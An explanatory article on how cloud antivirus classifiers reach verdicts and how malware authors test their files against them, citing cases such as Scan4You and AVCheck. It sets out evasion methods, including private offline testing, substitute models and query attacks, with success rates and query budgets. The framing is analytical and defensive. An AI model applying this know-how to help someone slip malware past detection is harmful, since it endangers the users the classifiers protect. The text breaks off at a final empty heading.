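# Defending cloud malware classifiers against attackers who test their malware first

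## How a cloud malware classifier reaches a verdict

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom. Antivirus products try to recognise it before it runs, or soon after. They can match files against signatures, which are patterns taken from malware the vendor already knows, but signatures do little against malware that hasn't been catalogued. Vendors therefore also use malware classifiers, statistical models that learn from large collections of labelled files to estimate how likely an unfamiliar file is to be malicious. The models that need the most computing power run on the vendor's servers, "in the cloud", and the program on the customer's computer (the client) queries them over the internet. The answer, such as malware, clean or unknown, is called the verdict.

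Antivirus products detect more malware when they can reach the cloud. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives scanned 10,000 recent malware samples with 20 consumer products, both offline and online. On average, the products detected 91.2% of the samples offline and 96.8% online. Microsoft's detection rate rose from 89.2% to 98.1%, and Panda's from 56.1% to 88.2%. The laboratory then ran the samples that the scans had missed, so that the products could react to their behaviour, and the average share of samples stopped rose to 99.79%. The detection rates are probably a little low because the laboratory removes some samples that every product detects. AV-Comparatives also argues that keeping part of the protection in the cloud stops malware authors from adapting quickly to new detection rules. This claim is less certain than the measurements, since anyone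 who installs the product can also query the cloud, change a file after each verdict and query again.

### The path of one unknown file

At 11:17 a.m. on 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded Bad Rabbit, a newly released piece of ransomware disguised as an update for Flash, a browser plug-in. The computer ran Windows Defender Antivirus, and Microsoft later published the stages by which its defences checked the file. Microsoft's current documentation still describes much the same stages.

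The client first checks a file against signatures and runs small models that need little memory. Some of these models analyze the instructions that the file carries out in emulation, which means running it on a simulated computer inside the scanner. The client handles the great majority of files without the cloud. If a file looks suspicious but not clearly malicious, the client sends a query to the cloud.

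Such a query describes the file without including it. According to Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018), the description covered the file's behaviour in emulation, its name, size and structure, and several hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. An ordinary hash changes completely when one byte changes, but similar files have similar "fuzzy" hashes, so the cloud service can link a new file to a related one that is already known. About 30 cloud models scored the description in parallel. Further models and rules combined the scores with the file's reputation and lists of approved software, and the service replied within a fraction of a second.

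The individual scores can differ widely. At the 2018 Black Hat security conference, Microsoft researchers Parikh, Stewart and Treit showed the scores for one attack that mostly hit businesses in Canada. Three models put the probability of malware at 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08. Another, built on attributes that human analysts had chosen, put it at 0.99, and two more returned "unknown". Three models that combined these results gave scores of 0.27, 0.84 and 0.91, and the last score was high enough for a malware verdict.

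The models that worked from the description rated Bad Rabbit as suspicious, but none gave a probability high enough to block it. The cloud service instructed the client to lock the file, upload all of it and wait. A deep neural network on Microsoft's servers then put the probability that the uploaded file was malware at 81.6%. The service required 90% to block a file, so the client let Bad Rabbit run. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) gives timings for another file that took this route. The first answer came within 312 milliseconds, and the upload took about two seconds. By default, the client would hold a suspicious file for up to 10 seconds before letting it run.

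Meanwhile, the servers ran their own copy of the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. This is called detonation. A second network, which used the recorded behaviour as well as the file's contents, gave the file a score of 90.7%, just over the threshold for blocking. At 11:31 a customer in Ukraine downloaded the same file and the cloud blocked it. By then fourteen minutes had passed and nine customers had run the ransomware. From then on, a client could get a malware verdict by sending only the file's hash.

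Inspection continues after a program starts. Microsoft has described a client that monitors running programs for more than 500 attack techniques. When the client detects one, it sends the cloud a record of the program's actions and of the chain of programs around it. Models in the cloud can then trigger the client to block the threat.

### What leaves the computer, and when

Microsoft now states in its documentation that the client sends a file's metadata to the cloud when it cannot clearly determine by itself whether the file is malicious. The metadata include hashes, the file's size and signer, the address it came from, the program that launched it, and the system changes and network connections it made. They also include the machine's operating system version, security settings and location. The client can block the file until the verdict arrives or let it open while the cloud is still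 analyzing it.

If the metadata are not enough for a verdict, the service can request the whole file. By default, the client automatically uploads only file types that seldom contain personal information, such as programs, and asks the user about the rest. An administrator can allow all uploads or forbid them, and if they are forbidden, the cloud has only the metadata to analyze. According to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*, the lock-and-upload step applies only to files that come from the internet.

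Other vendors follow the same pattern with different limits. According to Sophos' *Sample Submission*, its servers request a copy of a file, up to 10 MB, when the file looks potentially malicious, its characteristics alone do not prove it, and Sophos does not already have a copy. Trend Micro collects a file's name, path, web address and signer for its machine-learning feature, and can forward suspicious files to a separate analysis system. ESET sells automatic upload of suspicious files as an add-on. Its business version runs the files in a cloud sandbox and lets administrators decide which files go there and how long they stay. Keeping files longer is useful because, according to ESET, an updated model may reclassify a stored file that an earlier model passed as clean, and ESET then notifies the customer.

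Vendors call this stream of data about files, events and machines telemetry. Its coverage is broad but incomplete. A vendor has complete copies of some files and descriptions of many more, but it may have nothing on a file that the client judged harmless on its own or that somebody tested on an offline machine.

### Features, training and thresholds

A model works on numbers, so software must first turn each file into a list of measurements, called features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 3.2 million files, represents each Windows program with 2,568 numbers. These include how often each byte value occurs, the contents of the headers that Windows reads when it loads the program, whether any of 76 telling text patterns appear, certain properties of the file's digital signature (such as the number of certificates and whether the signer issued the certificate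 to itself), and the warnings a parser raises on reading the file. All of these are static features, which software can compute without running the file. Behavioural features record what the program does in emulation, in a sandbox or on the customer's machine. They can expose a program that hides its purpose until it runs, but they take longer to collect, a delay that left Bad Rabbit's first victims unprotected. Commercial models can use far more features than the public ones. Parikh and colleagues listed one with more than 16 million, drawn from static, behavioural and contextual data.

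Engineers train a model by giving an algorithm labelled files and letting it adjust the model until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The labels depend on judgement. Joyce and colleagues took theirs from VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign if none did when it was scanned again at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded everything in between, which removed doubtful files that a real product still has to classify. They trained on the first 52 weeks of files and tested on the next 12. The order matters because malware changes, and a random split would let a model train on files from the period it is supposed to predict.

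The model computes a score *s(x)* from a file's list of features *x*, and the product blocks the file when *s(x)* ≥ *t*. The vendor must choose the threshold *t*. Lowering it catches more malware but also flags more harmless software. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless files that the classifier wrongly flags. The *EMBER2024* classifier detected 94.48% of malicious test files at a threshold where it also flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

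The classifier did much worse on a set of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal had detected at first. Joyce and colleagues used a measure that falls when a classifier misses malware or raises false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score. Tested with the same harmless files, the classifier scored 0.90 on malware families absent from its training data, but only 0.57 on the initially undetected files. Novelty alone seems to lower a classifier's score less than whatever made those files evasive.

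### Why false alarms constrain everything

A false positive rate of 1% may look respectable in a research paper, but no vendor could ship it. In 2018 Parikh and colleagues put the load on Microsoft's cloud service at about 2.3 billion queries a day. Suppose that nearly all of those queries concern harmless files, and that the service gets one in a million wrong:

2,300,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2,300 wrong alarms a day.

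At 1%, the same traffic would produce 23 million false alarms. Microsoft counted its malware blocks at that time in "millions" a day, so false alarms might well have outnumbered correct blocks. They would also be spread unevenly, because many queries concern the same popular programs, and a single mistake about one of those programs can affect thousands of people.

Microsoft's 2018 slides give a false positive rate of one in a million for one model with its threshold at 0.90. Models have higher rates before calibration. On an hour of live traffic, an uncalibrated combining model wrongly flagged 29,540 of about eight million harmless instances, or 0.37%, and caught 82% of the malicious ones. An earlier run caught 92%, but it used features that revealed the right answer, which the researchers then removed.

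More recent figures measure different quantities. Microsoft (2026) reports more than 165 trillion security signals a day, but signals are a much broader category than classifier queries, so this figure cannot replace the 2.3 billion. It also reports about 4.7 million blocks of new malware files a day. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports an average of 500,000 malicious files detected a day in 2025, 7% more than the year before.

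AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) notes that a single customer's report of a false alarm can create a great deal of engineering and support work, and that some false alarms lead to lost data or an unusable system. It also notes that a vendor can easily score high on detection by ignoring false alarms. In the laboratory's March 2026 test, false alarms ranged from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda, with 3 for Microsoft. Panda also had the lowest online detection rate of the 20 products. Moving one model's threshold trades detection against false alarms, but a product with a better model and better data can do better on both.

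A high threshold reduces false alarms but lets some malware through. A threshold of 80% would have stopped Bad Rabbit on the first computer, and Microsoft offers stricter settings to organisations that will accept more false alarms. Such a setting is much harder to justify as a default for hundreds of millions of customers. An attacker therefore only needs a malicious file to score below the threshold, even if it still looks suspicious.

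### Files, features and the basic attacks

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally distinguishes the problem space from the feature space, and how an attacker might lower a file's score depends on this distinction. The problem space *Z* contains real objects, in this case files that must still run, and the feature space *X* contains lists of *n* numbers. A feature mapping φ: *Z* → *X* turns a file *z* into its features, *x* = φ(*z*), and the classifier works only on *x*.

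An attacker who knows the model can calculate a list *x′* that would score as clean, but turning *x′* back into a program is difficult. Different files can share the same features, and some lists of numbers correspond to no file at all, so φ has no inverse. It is usually not differentiable either. Gradient methods, which calculate which way to change each input number, work well on images, but *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) explains that attackers can hardly apply them directly to programs because of these properties of φ. The attacker can also make only certain changes. The altered file must keep its malicious function, look plausible to a human analyst and survive any clean-up the defender applies before classification, and a change aimed at one feature tends to disturb others.

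*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) concludes that only attacks on real files give an accurate picture of the threat, so results from feature space alone deserve some suspicion. But the gap between feature space and real files does not protect a classifier by itself. Pierazzi and colleagues automatically produced thousands of working Android apps that evaded a well-known classifier, each in a few minutes.

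NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by when they happen. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker alters a malicious file so that the model misjudges it. Researchers measure success by the evasion rate, the share of malware samples that an attack causes the model to judge clean. Poisoning happens during learning, when the attacker feeds the system false data. Parikh and colleagues described a real case in which attackers sent Microsoft artificial traffic to build a good reputation for a digital certificate.

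In a query attack, the attacker submits a file to the target classifier, reads the verdict, then changes the file and resubmits it until it passes. Each submission made to learn how the classifier judges a file is a probe. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the file on a substitute model and then uses it against the real one. The real model can make the same mistake as the substitute even though the attacker never probed it.

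How much an attacker learns from a probe depends on what the classifier returns. With hard-label access, the attacker sees only the verdict. With score access, the attacker also sees the classifier's numerical confidence, and can infer from a drop from 0.99 to 0.93 that the last change helped, even though the verdict is still malware.

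## Where attackers test malware and what the vendor can see

Attackers can collect many verdicts without contacting the vendor. They can test a file on a copy of the product with its internet connection cut, or pay a counter-antivirus service. These services are criminal businesses that scan malware with many products and promise not to pass the samples to vendors. Attackers can also test in ways the vendor may see, by uploading the file to a public scanner such as VirusTotal, which shares files with the security industry, or by trying it on a live product that can reach the vendor's servers.

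| Test site | What the attacker learns | What the vendor sees | How well the result predicts the cloud verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected copy | The verdict of one product's signatures and local models | Nothing | Poorly, but better than no test |
| Counter-antivirus service | The verdicts of dozens of products | Usually no files, sometimes web addresses | Poorly if the operator blocks cloud queries |
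| Public scanner | The verdicts of about 70 products | The file itself | Uncertain, and only for a short time |
| Live product | The verdict a customer would probably get | A description of the file, details of the machine and sometimes the whole file | Best, but the verdict can change within minutes |

### What each test is worth

An attacker with a disconnected copy can repeat the test as often as they like. In their 2018 slides, Parikh and colleagues listed "silent" brute-force attacks as the drawback of models that run on the client. The test covers only the client, however, and the 2026 scans by AV-Comparatives give a rough idea of what a pass is worth. Microsoft's product missed 10.8% of the samples offline and 1.9% online. If the online scan caught everything that the offline scan caught, the share of offline passes that also passed online was

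1.9 / 10.8 ≈ 18%.

The cloud would probably still detect a file that had passed offline, but the file's chance of getting through had risen from 1.9% to about 18%. The same calculation for the average of all 20 products gives a rise from 3.2% to 36%. Nobody had altered these samples to pass the offline scan, so the figures for a deliberately altered file could be higher or lower. The products also stopped most of the remaining samples once those samples ran.

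A counter-antivirus service saves the attacker from installing and updating dozens of antivirus products. According to the security company eSentire, criminals disguise malware with a "crypter", a program that encodes it, then upload the result to the service, read the verdicts and repeat until few enough products detect it. The company's *Operation Endgame Disrupts AVCheck, Forces Threat Actors to Seek Alternatives* describes one seller who advertised a crypter with a scan in which only 1 of 40 products had detected the malware.

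How well such a result predicts the cloud verdict depends on how the operator has set up the products. If the operator blocks all traffic to the vendors, customers get the same verdicts as from a disconnected copy. If the products can query the cloud, the verdicts are more accurate, but the operator can't offer complete secrecy because each vendor receives at least a description of the file.

Testing malware on a public scanner gives security vendors access to it. VirusTotal stores every file it receives, according to heise online's *Operation Endgame*, and Trend Micro's researchers found that criminals generally avoid such services because they share data with security companies. Some undetected malware still reaches VirusTotal, including the initially undetected files in *EMBER2024*, though victims or researchers may have uploaded many of them. A clean result on a public scanner is also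 weak evidence that a file will stay undetected, because vendors can now analyze the sample. The scanner also lacks some of the context that a customer's computer would supply, such as the address the file came from and the program that launched it.

A live product supplies that context and returns the real cloud verdict. But the attacker's machine differs from the victim's in location, settings and history, and the verdict may change. Before any customer encounters the malware, a live test can trigger the same upload and detonation process that led Microsoft to block Bad Rabbit.

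### Must attackers test where the vendor can watch?

In 2019 Microsoft wrote that attackers used to test new versions of their malware offline until they passed, then launch the campaign knowing that antivirus products would not block it at first. Against cloud models, it argued, attackers must either forgo testing or test in the cloud, "where we can observe them and react even before they begin". Parikh and colleagues had made the same point a year earlier, writing that with models in the cloud there is "no private brute forcing".

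If a model exists only on the vendor's servers, nobody can get its verdict on a file without sending the vendor something. This part of Microsoft's argument is hard to dispute, but whether it protects customers depends on several other conditions, most of which Microsoft left out when presenting the argument.

A cloud model scores a file only if the client queries the cloud about it. A file that looks harmless to the client may start without being scored, and offline testing is a good way for attackers to find such files. The program's behaviour may still trigger a query later, but by then the malware is already active.

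The vendor also has to notice the test, and a dozen probes from an ordinary-looking computer are easy to miss among billions of queries a day. A record of the probes helps customers only if software or an analyst picks them out before the attack. There can be little time to do this, as Trend Micro has seen criminals check web addresses minutes before using them.

Microsoft's two alternatives leave out a third option, in which attackers block telemetry, test the client thoroughly in private, and then attack without having tested the cloud. On the figures above, this gives them a modest chance of success against a single victim. That is enough for a criminal who sends different files to thousands of people and can learn from which of the first infections succeed. An intruder who has one chance to enter a particular company, and loses it if an alarm goes off, has much more reason to worry about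 the cloud. Microsoft's argument therefore seems stronger for careful, targeted attacks than for mass campaigns, although a mass campaign also gives the vendor more samples to learn from.

A good substitute model would weaken the argument further. Anyone can train a classifier on public data such as *EMBER2024*. If the files that fool this classifier also fool the real one often enough, the attacker can do all the trial and error privately, and the vendor won't see the malware until the attack. Such a substitute should match a static model better than a whole cloud service, because the attacker lacks most of the service's data on reputation, machines and behaviour. But the attacker only needs a substitute that makes some of the same mistakes as the real classifier. Cloud models therefore make private testing less accurate but don't prevent it, and vendors can't tell how much of it still happens.

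### Scan4You

The counter-antivirus service Scan4You, which operated from 2009 to 2017, is the best-documented case of a vendor watching criminals test malware, and it also shows how much testing a vendor can miss. Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs ran the service, partly from the servers of a Latvian internet provider. It scanned files with more than 35 antivirus products and charged 15 cents for a single scan or $30 a month for 100,000 scans. Customers could also connect their own software to the service and scan automatically. The developer of Citadel, malware that infected more than 11 million computers, built this connection into his toolkit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* records that another customer tested the malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from American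 shops.

Scan4You told its customers that it would send no reports to antivirus developers. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* explains that the operators usually switched off reporting for scanned files, so Trend Micro received data on them only for limited periods. But Scan4You also offered to check whether security products blocked a given web address, and from April 2012 it sent those checks to Trend Micro's servers.

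Trend Micro's researchers noticed the checks that summer while following a group that infected people through compromised advertisements. Minutes before the group used a new web address, somebody in Latvia would check whether Trend Micro already blocked it. The same few network addresses checked many other malicious sites, including some that the company had never seen. They also regularly looked up a meaningless test address containing Scan4You's name, which the operators used to make sure their scripts still worked. Trend Micro logged this traffic for five years. It could often block new malicious domains before criminals used them, according to Trend Micro's *Operators of Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Convicted*.

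This is limited support for Microsoft's claim that a vendor who sees a test can react before the attack, because Trend Micro is describing its own success and doesn't say how many domains it blocked. The circumstances were also unusually favourable, since the checks from all of Scan4You's customers, and from several smaller services that resold its scans, came from a few addresses that the researchers could recognise. Scan4You's operators had either overlooked the leak or chosen not to mention it, whereas a competitor, VirusCheckMate, warned its customers about a similar arrangement. Most importantly, the leak exposed web addresses, while the malware files, which a cloud classifier would need to see, mostly stayed hidden.

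Trend Micro shared its findings with the FBI from 2014, and police arrested both men in Latvia in 2017. Martisevs testified against Bondars at the 2018 trial. The jury convicted Bondars of conspiracy and of aiding computer intrusions. The judge put the losses at $20.5 billion and sentenced him to 14 years. Diaz (2020), in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, gave the appeals court's reasons for upholding the conviction and called anonymity the service's "key feature". A vendor's observation of criminals can also become an issue in court. According to the opinion, Bondars claimed that Trend Micro had improperly accessed Scan4You's administration page. The trial judge let his lawyer question an FBI agent about the company's information but barred the lawyer from suggesting that the agent had broken the law by receiving it.

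On 9 May 2017 the number of new domains checked through Scan4You fell to zero. Trend Micro expected the customers to move to VirusCheckMate, but that service's traffic stayed flat in May and June, and the company concluded that most of them had stopped using public counter-antivirus services. That conclusion may be too hopeful, because the measurement covered a few weeks and included only the web address checks that reached Trend Micro. Customers who set up their own scanners, or moved to a service whose checks didn't reach Trend Micro, would also have disappeared from the data. Some experienced groups had long tested in-house. The fraud group Rove Digital, for example, already had a private scanner in 2009.

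### AVCheck and its successors

AVCheck was among the largest services for testing malware when American authorities, working with the Dutch and Finnish police, seized its domain on 27 May 2025. They also seized three domains that sold crypting, and the server behind the sites. The seizure was part of Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against suppliers of tools for malware attacks. Undercover investigators had bought services from the sites to confirm their purpose, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*.

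The warrant applications describe the customers. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* quotes an FBI statement linking a Ryuk ransomware developer to accounts at several counter-antivirus and crypting services. The FBI also connected one of the crypting sites to at least 37 other investigations. Criminals had used the seized sites for more than a decade.

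Arghire's *Counter Antivirus Service AVCheck Shut Down by Law Enforcement* reported that the authorities had seized the service's database, with email addresses and other data that tied its use to ransomware groups. The official announcements are less specific. The American prosecutors mentioned linked email addresses and other data, and the Dutch police said the investigation had produced key evidence on AVCheck's administrators and users. The police also put up a fake login page to confront and warn anyone who tried to use the service. Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* explains that they worked with the antivirus companies in Project Melissa, a Dutch partnership against ransomware, because services like AVCheck abuse legal antivirus software. Neither announcement mentions stored malware samples or their transfer to vendors, so the benefit to classifiers,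 as opposed to criminal investigations, is unknown.

The evidence led to a further arrest on 11 January 2026, when Dutch military police detained a 33-year-old man at Schiphol airport. Prosecutors suspected him and two of his companies of letting criminals test whether antivirus programs detected their malware. Their statement, as reported in Blik op Nieuws' *Man (33) op Schiphol aangehouden in onderzoek naar cybercriminaliteit*, refers to a separate inquiry that grew out of the 2025 case and does not name AVCheck. SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* identifies him as AVCheck's suspected operator.

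Trend Micro found Scan4You in its own telemetry and took the information to the FBI, whereas the published evidence in the AVCheck case came from undercover purchases and seized data. The antivirus companies appear in that case as partners of the police.

eSentire saw criminals move to other services soon after AVCheck closed, whereas Trend Micro's line for one competitor stayed flat in 2017. eSentire listed five services in active use. One had advertised on a hacking forum on 14 May 2025, almost two weeks before the seizure, so at least one replacement was already operating. eSentire gives no volumes and Trend Micro gives no total, so the two accounts don't show whether a takedown reduces testing overall. It is also unclear which of the five services were still running in late 2026, or whether one had replaced AVCheck as the leading service.

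Operation Endgame has continued. In *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, Otto (2026) reported in November that Europol and nine countries had dismantled the networks behind three more kinds of malware, CastleRAT, Gootloader and StealC. Attackers are still producing malware on that scale, so the demand for private testing presumably remains.

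### Account checks, licences and rate limits

Vendors can also try to make testing harder by supplying their products on stricter terms. They could verify each user's identity, limit each licence to a few machines, or cap the number of queries an installation may send. There is little public evidence on how well such controls work against malware authors, and most of what follows is inferred from how the products and services operate.

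Account checks are of limited use because antivirus protection is easy to obtain. Microsoft's antivirus comes with Windows. AV-Comparatives' *Summary Report 2025* (2025) reviews free products from Avast, AVG and Avira, and covers the availability of trial versions. BetaNews' *AV-Comparatives' 2025 tests reveal which Windows antivirus tools perform best* reports that several free products protected computers about as well as paid ones, and that AV-Comparatives recommends trying a product before buying it. A vendor that required proof of identity for a paid product would do little to stop an attacker from testing on a free one with a similar engine. Requiring it for free products as well would drive away some of the people who most need them, and the vendor would lose their telemetry.

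Licence enforcement works better against counter-antivirus services, because they have to keep many products installed and up to date. Trend Micro describes how difficult it is to manage around 100 virtual machines that need regular updates while their reporting stays switched off. Even if the operator blocks cloud queries, the products still need fresh signatures, and requesting them may reveal a licence number and a network address. A vendor that links a licence to a criminal scanner can cancel the licence, so that the operator loses some money and time, or leave it active and pass the information to the police.

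Trend Micro estimated that Scan4You earned about $15,000 a month in 2013, and perhaps two or three times as much later, so repeatedly losing its licences for 35 products might have hurt the business. But vendors would sometimes cancel an honest customer's licence too, leaving that customer without protection, because a factory or laboratory may have good reasons to keep its computers offline.

Rate limits apply only to connected products, and they work better against a shared scanning service than against a single malware author. Scan4You's monthly revenue in 2013 would correspond to 100,000 scans at 15 cents each, or about 3,300 a day, and to up to 50 million scans a month at the subscription price. Thousands of unfamiliar programs a day would look strange on a home computer, but an author who tries 30 versions of one file would stay below any limit that ordinary customers could tolerate.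 Heavy or unusual use can also be legitimate, since software developers create new, unknown programs all day, a large company may send all its queries from one network address, and a testing laboratory scans thousands of malware samples.

The vendor must also decide what happens when an installation reaches its limit. Blocking every unknown file causes more false alarms, while letting them all run leaves the customer unprotected against any that are malicious. A compromise is to fall back on the client's own models. An attacker then learns no more than they would from an offline test, but an honest user who reaches the limit has weaker protection until it resets.

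Registration may be more useful for tracing attackers afterwards than for keeping them out. The email addresses and accounts that customers had left with criminal services helped the FBI connect those services with Ryuk. Requiring accounts at public scanners could create similar evidence, but it would disadvantage people with honest reasons for anonymity. For example, a company that finds malware built specially for its network may want a second opinion on the file without revealing that it has discovered the intrusion. Bondars's lawyers cited this legitimate need for anonymous scanning in his defence, but the jury had ample evidence that Scan4You served a different purpose, including its advertisements on hacking forums.

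## How repeated queries lead to evasion, and what they cost

An attacker in a query attack starts with malware that works but that the classifier detects, and looks for a version that works and passes. Let *z* be the original file, φ(*z*) its list of features, *s* the classifier's score and *t* the threshold for blocking. Let *W*(*z*) be the set of files that still run and still do what *z* does. The attacker wants

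a file *z′* in *W*(*z*) with *s*(φ(*z′*)) < *t*.

The attacker doesn't know *s*, so they have to search, using all the answers so far to choose each new variant. They stop at the first clean verdict or when they run out of queries. An evasion rate is therefore hard to interpret without the query budget. A classifier that 90% of samples evade within 10 queries is much weaker than one where reaching that rate takes 10,000.

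With score access, the attacker can improve a file gradually. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) frames this as finding the lowest score reachable with a limited number of changes. With hard-label access, a change that nearly worked looks the same as a useless one. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by first training an attack program on a substitute classifier. The program learns by trial and error which change to make next and when a query to the real classifier is worth making.

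Attackers can also get something like a score from products that return only verdicts, by counting how many flag a file. When Scano and colleagues tested apps on VirusTotal, their program tried to minimise this count. A fall from 19 detections to 15 shows that a change helped, even though 15 products still detect the file. A counter-antivirus service that scans with 40 products may therefore give its customers more useful feedback than a single product's verdict would.

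### What the attacker knows beforehand

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov divided an attacker's knowledge into three parts: the features, the training data and the learning algorithm. They tested several combinations on PDFrate, an online service that estimated how likely a PDF was to be malicious. Their 100 malicious PDFs originally scored close to 100%. An attacker who knew and could influence only some of the features lowered the median score to about 33%. One who also knew the algorithm and had the training data lowered it to about 28%. They also warned that a target might detect online probing, which made a fully offline attack more attractive.

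Kaspersky has applied a similar scheme to cloud classifiers. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, perhaps because the vendor shipped it with the client. In a grey-box attack, the model stays on the vendor's servers but the client computes the features. The attacker can study the client to learn what the features are, and can scan any file to get its label. In a black-box attack, the client sends whole files and the attacker sees neither features nor model. Kaspersky considered the grey-box case typical, because privacy law and limits on traffic prevent vendors from collecting every file.

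Kaspersky then attacked a neural network similar to one in its own products. It had trained the network on about 300 million files and set the threshold so that one harmless file in 100,000 caused a false alarm. With full knowledge of the network, the attack stopped it from detecting about 89% of the malicious files. Attacks prepared on substitute networks with different designs and training files did about as well. Kaspersky simplified the step of converting features back into files, so these rates are probably closer to feature-space results than to what an attacker would achieve with working programs. Even so, keeping a model on the server seems to give it little protection if attackers can reconstruct its features.

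### Why files are harder to change than images, and also easier

Altered malware must still run, whereas an image remains valid even if an attacker changes every pixel slightly. McFadden and colleagues explain how this limits attacks on Android classifiers, whose features mostly record whether an app contains something. To add a feature, the attacker must add the corresponding material to the app. Removing a feature may mean removing something the malware needs, so many attacks only add features.

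An altered program may also stop working without anyone noticing. Researchers have often checked only that the altered app installs and starts, although malware can do its malicious work later and in the background. Scano and colleagues ran original and altered apps on a phone and compared their behaviour. Forty-six of 50 apps altered by their own method passed this test, compared with 28 of 50 for AdvDroidZero, an earlier attack. They also tried the published code for the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which had reportedly produced thousands of working apps. Against one classifier, it built only 4 of 100 apps, and none of the 4 ran properly. After two repairs, all the apps ran, but only about two-thirds of those tested kept their original behaviour. Evasion rates reported in older Android studies may therefore be considerably too high.

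An attacker who gets a single clean verdict from a behavioural classifier can't be sure that the file will pass again on a victim's machine. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tarallo* that the same malware can behave quite differently from one run to the next, so a change that hides its behaviour in one run may fail in another. They reduced this problem by recording several runs before preparing the attack, and reached success rates of up to 99% against two research classifiers in a sandbox.

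In other respects, attackers can change files more freely than images, because an altered image usually has to look much like the original, while few people inspect the contents of a program. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on antivirus products, one earlier attack method changed or added, on average, more than three times as many bytes as the original file contained. A comparable change to an image would not count as a small disturbance.

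Scano and colleagues also reject Pierazzi and colleagues' requirement that an altered program look plausible to an analyst. They argue that fooling a classifier and fooling a person are different goals, and that nobody has tested with real analysts which altered apps look plausible. They seem right about the immediate verdict, which comes from software. Plausibility matters more afterwards, since a strange-looking file that reaches an analyst may not evade detection for long.

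### How many queries evasion takes

Three studies from 2026 give query counts. They measured different things, so the rates in the table are not a ranking.

| Study | Target | What the attacker sees | Queries | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scano and colleagues | Four Android classifiers, apps from 2018 | Score | 10 per app | 96%, or about 88% counting only working apps |
| Scano and colleagues | Three Android classifiers, apps from 2020–2022 | Score | 10 per app | 85%, or about 78% counting only working apps |
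| McFadden and colleagues | Seven Android classifiers, usually with an imperfect substitute | Verdict only | At most 20 per app, 7.4 on average | 78.8% |
| McFadden and colleagues | The same classifiers, with a closely matched substitute | Verdict only | At most 20 per app, 3.6 on average | 96.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | 11 Windows antivirus products without cloud analysis | Verdict only | 66.5 per file while studying the products | 83.8% |

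Scano and colleagues used 100 detected malicious apps from each of two collections. The older apps were easier to disguise, and the difference was larger for AdvDroidZero. With 40 queries per app, it evaded detection 84% of the time on the older apps but only 31% on the newer ones. DroidBreaker's rates for working apps are estimates, because the researchers tested a sample of the altered apps and applied the result to all of them.

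On VirusTotal, again with 10 queries, the average share of products that detected an app fell from 27% to 13%. A control change that altered each file's hash but not its code lowered the share to 22%, so some of the fall had little to do with machine learning. An average of 13% means that about nine of the 70 products still flagged an app, but a victim usually runs only one product, so an attacker does not usually need to evade them all.

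McFadden and colleagues tested their program on 1,764 combinations of substitute and target classifiers, which could differ in design, features and the year of their training data. A control program that chose its changes and when to query at random still evaded detection in 59.4% of cases. Most of the evasion rate therefore came from the weakness of the classifiers and the changes available to the attacker, and learning added about 19 percentage points. When the researchers used a stricter rule for labelling apps in the data as malware, the learning program's evasion rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%.

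McFadden and colleagues measured evasion in feature space, calculating how each change would affect an app's features. Earlier work had defined these changes for real apps, but Scano and colleagues found that this kind of change tends to break apps, so the evasion rate for working malware could be well below 78.8%.

The study by Yang and colleagues comes closest to testing what customers run. It covered 11 products, including those of Microsoft, Kaspersky, ESET and Avast. For each product, the researchers first queried altered versions of known malware to find which small parts of each file the product's verdict depended on. They then trained a substitute model to predict these parts in new files, and used its predictions to prepare the attack. Evasion rates ranged from 75% to 92%. Two earlier methods that lacked this information about the products' decisions averaged 9.4% and 20.9%. In a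 separate check on 48 malware samples, about 92% still worked after being altered.

That comparison may explain the more reassuring result in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026). Most of ten leading antivirus products withstood malware altered by several automatic generators, though some other products on VirusTotal let many of the altered files through. Leading products appear to resist generic disguises fairly well but do much worse against an attacker who has first studied the particular product.

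Studying a product takes many queries. The training collection for each product contained 100,478 malicious files. At 66.5 queries per file, this comes to

100,478 × 66.5 ≈ 6.7 million queries per product.

Yang and colleagues ran the products offline or in sandboxes, with no limit on the number of queries. At their average of 1.91 seconds per file, testing takes a little over two days for each product, and the vendor doesn't see the queries. If an attacker sent 6.7 million related queries to a live cloud service, the vendor could see and limit them. After seven months of product updates, the evasion rate of files prepared earlier had fallen by only about seven percentage points, so the results stay useful for some time.

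Yang and colleagues acknowledge that cloud analysis, sandboxes or monitoring of the running program might still have caught the files. Their 83.8% therefore measures how well an attacker can defeat the local part of a product in private, not the success rate of an attack on a customer. The AV-Comparatives scans show how much the cloud adds for ordinary malware, but there is no comparable figure for files prepared with this method.

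### Why the number of queries can mislead

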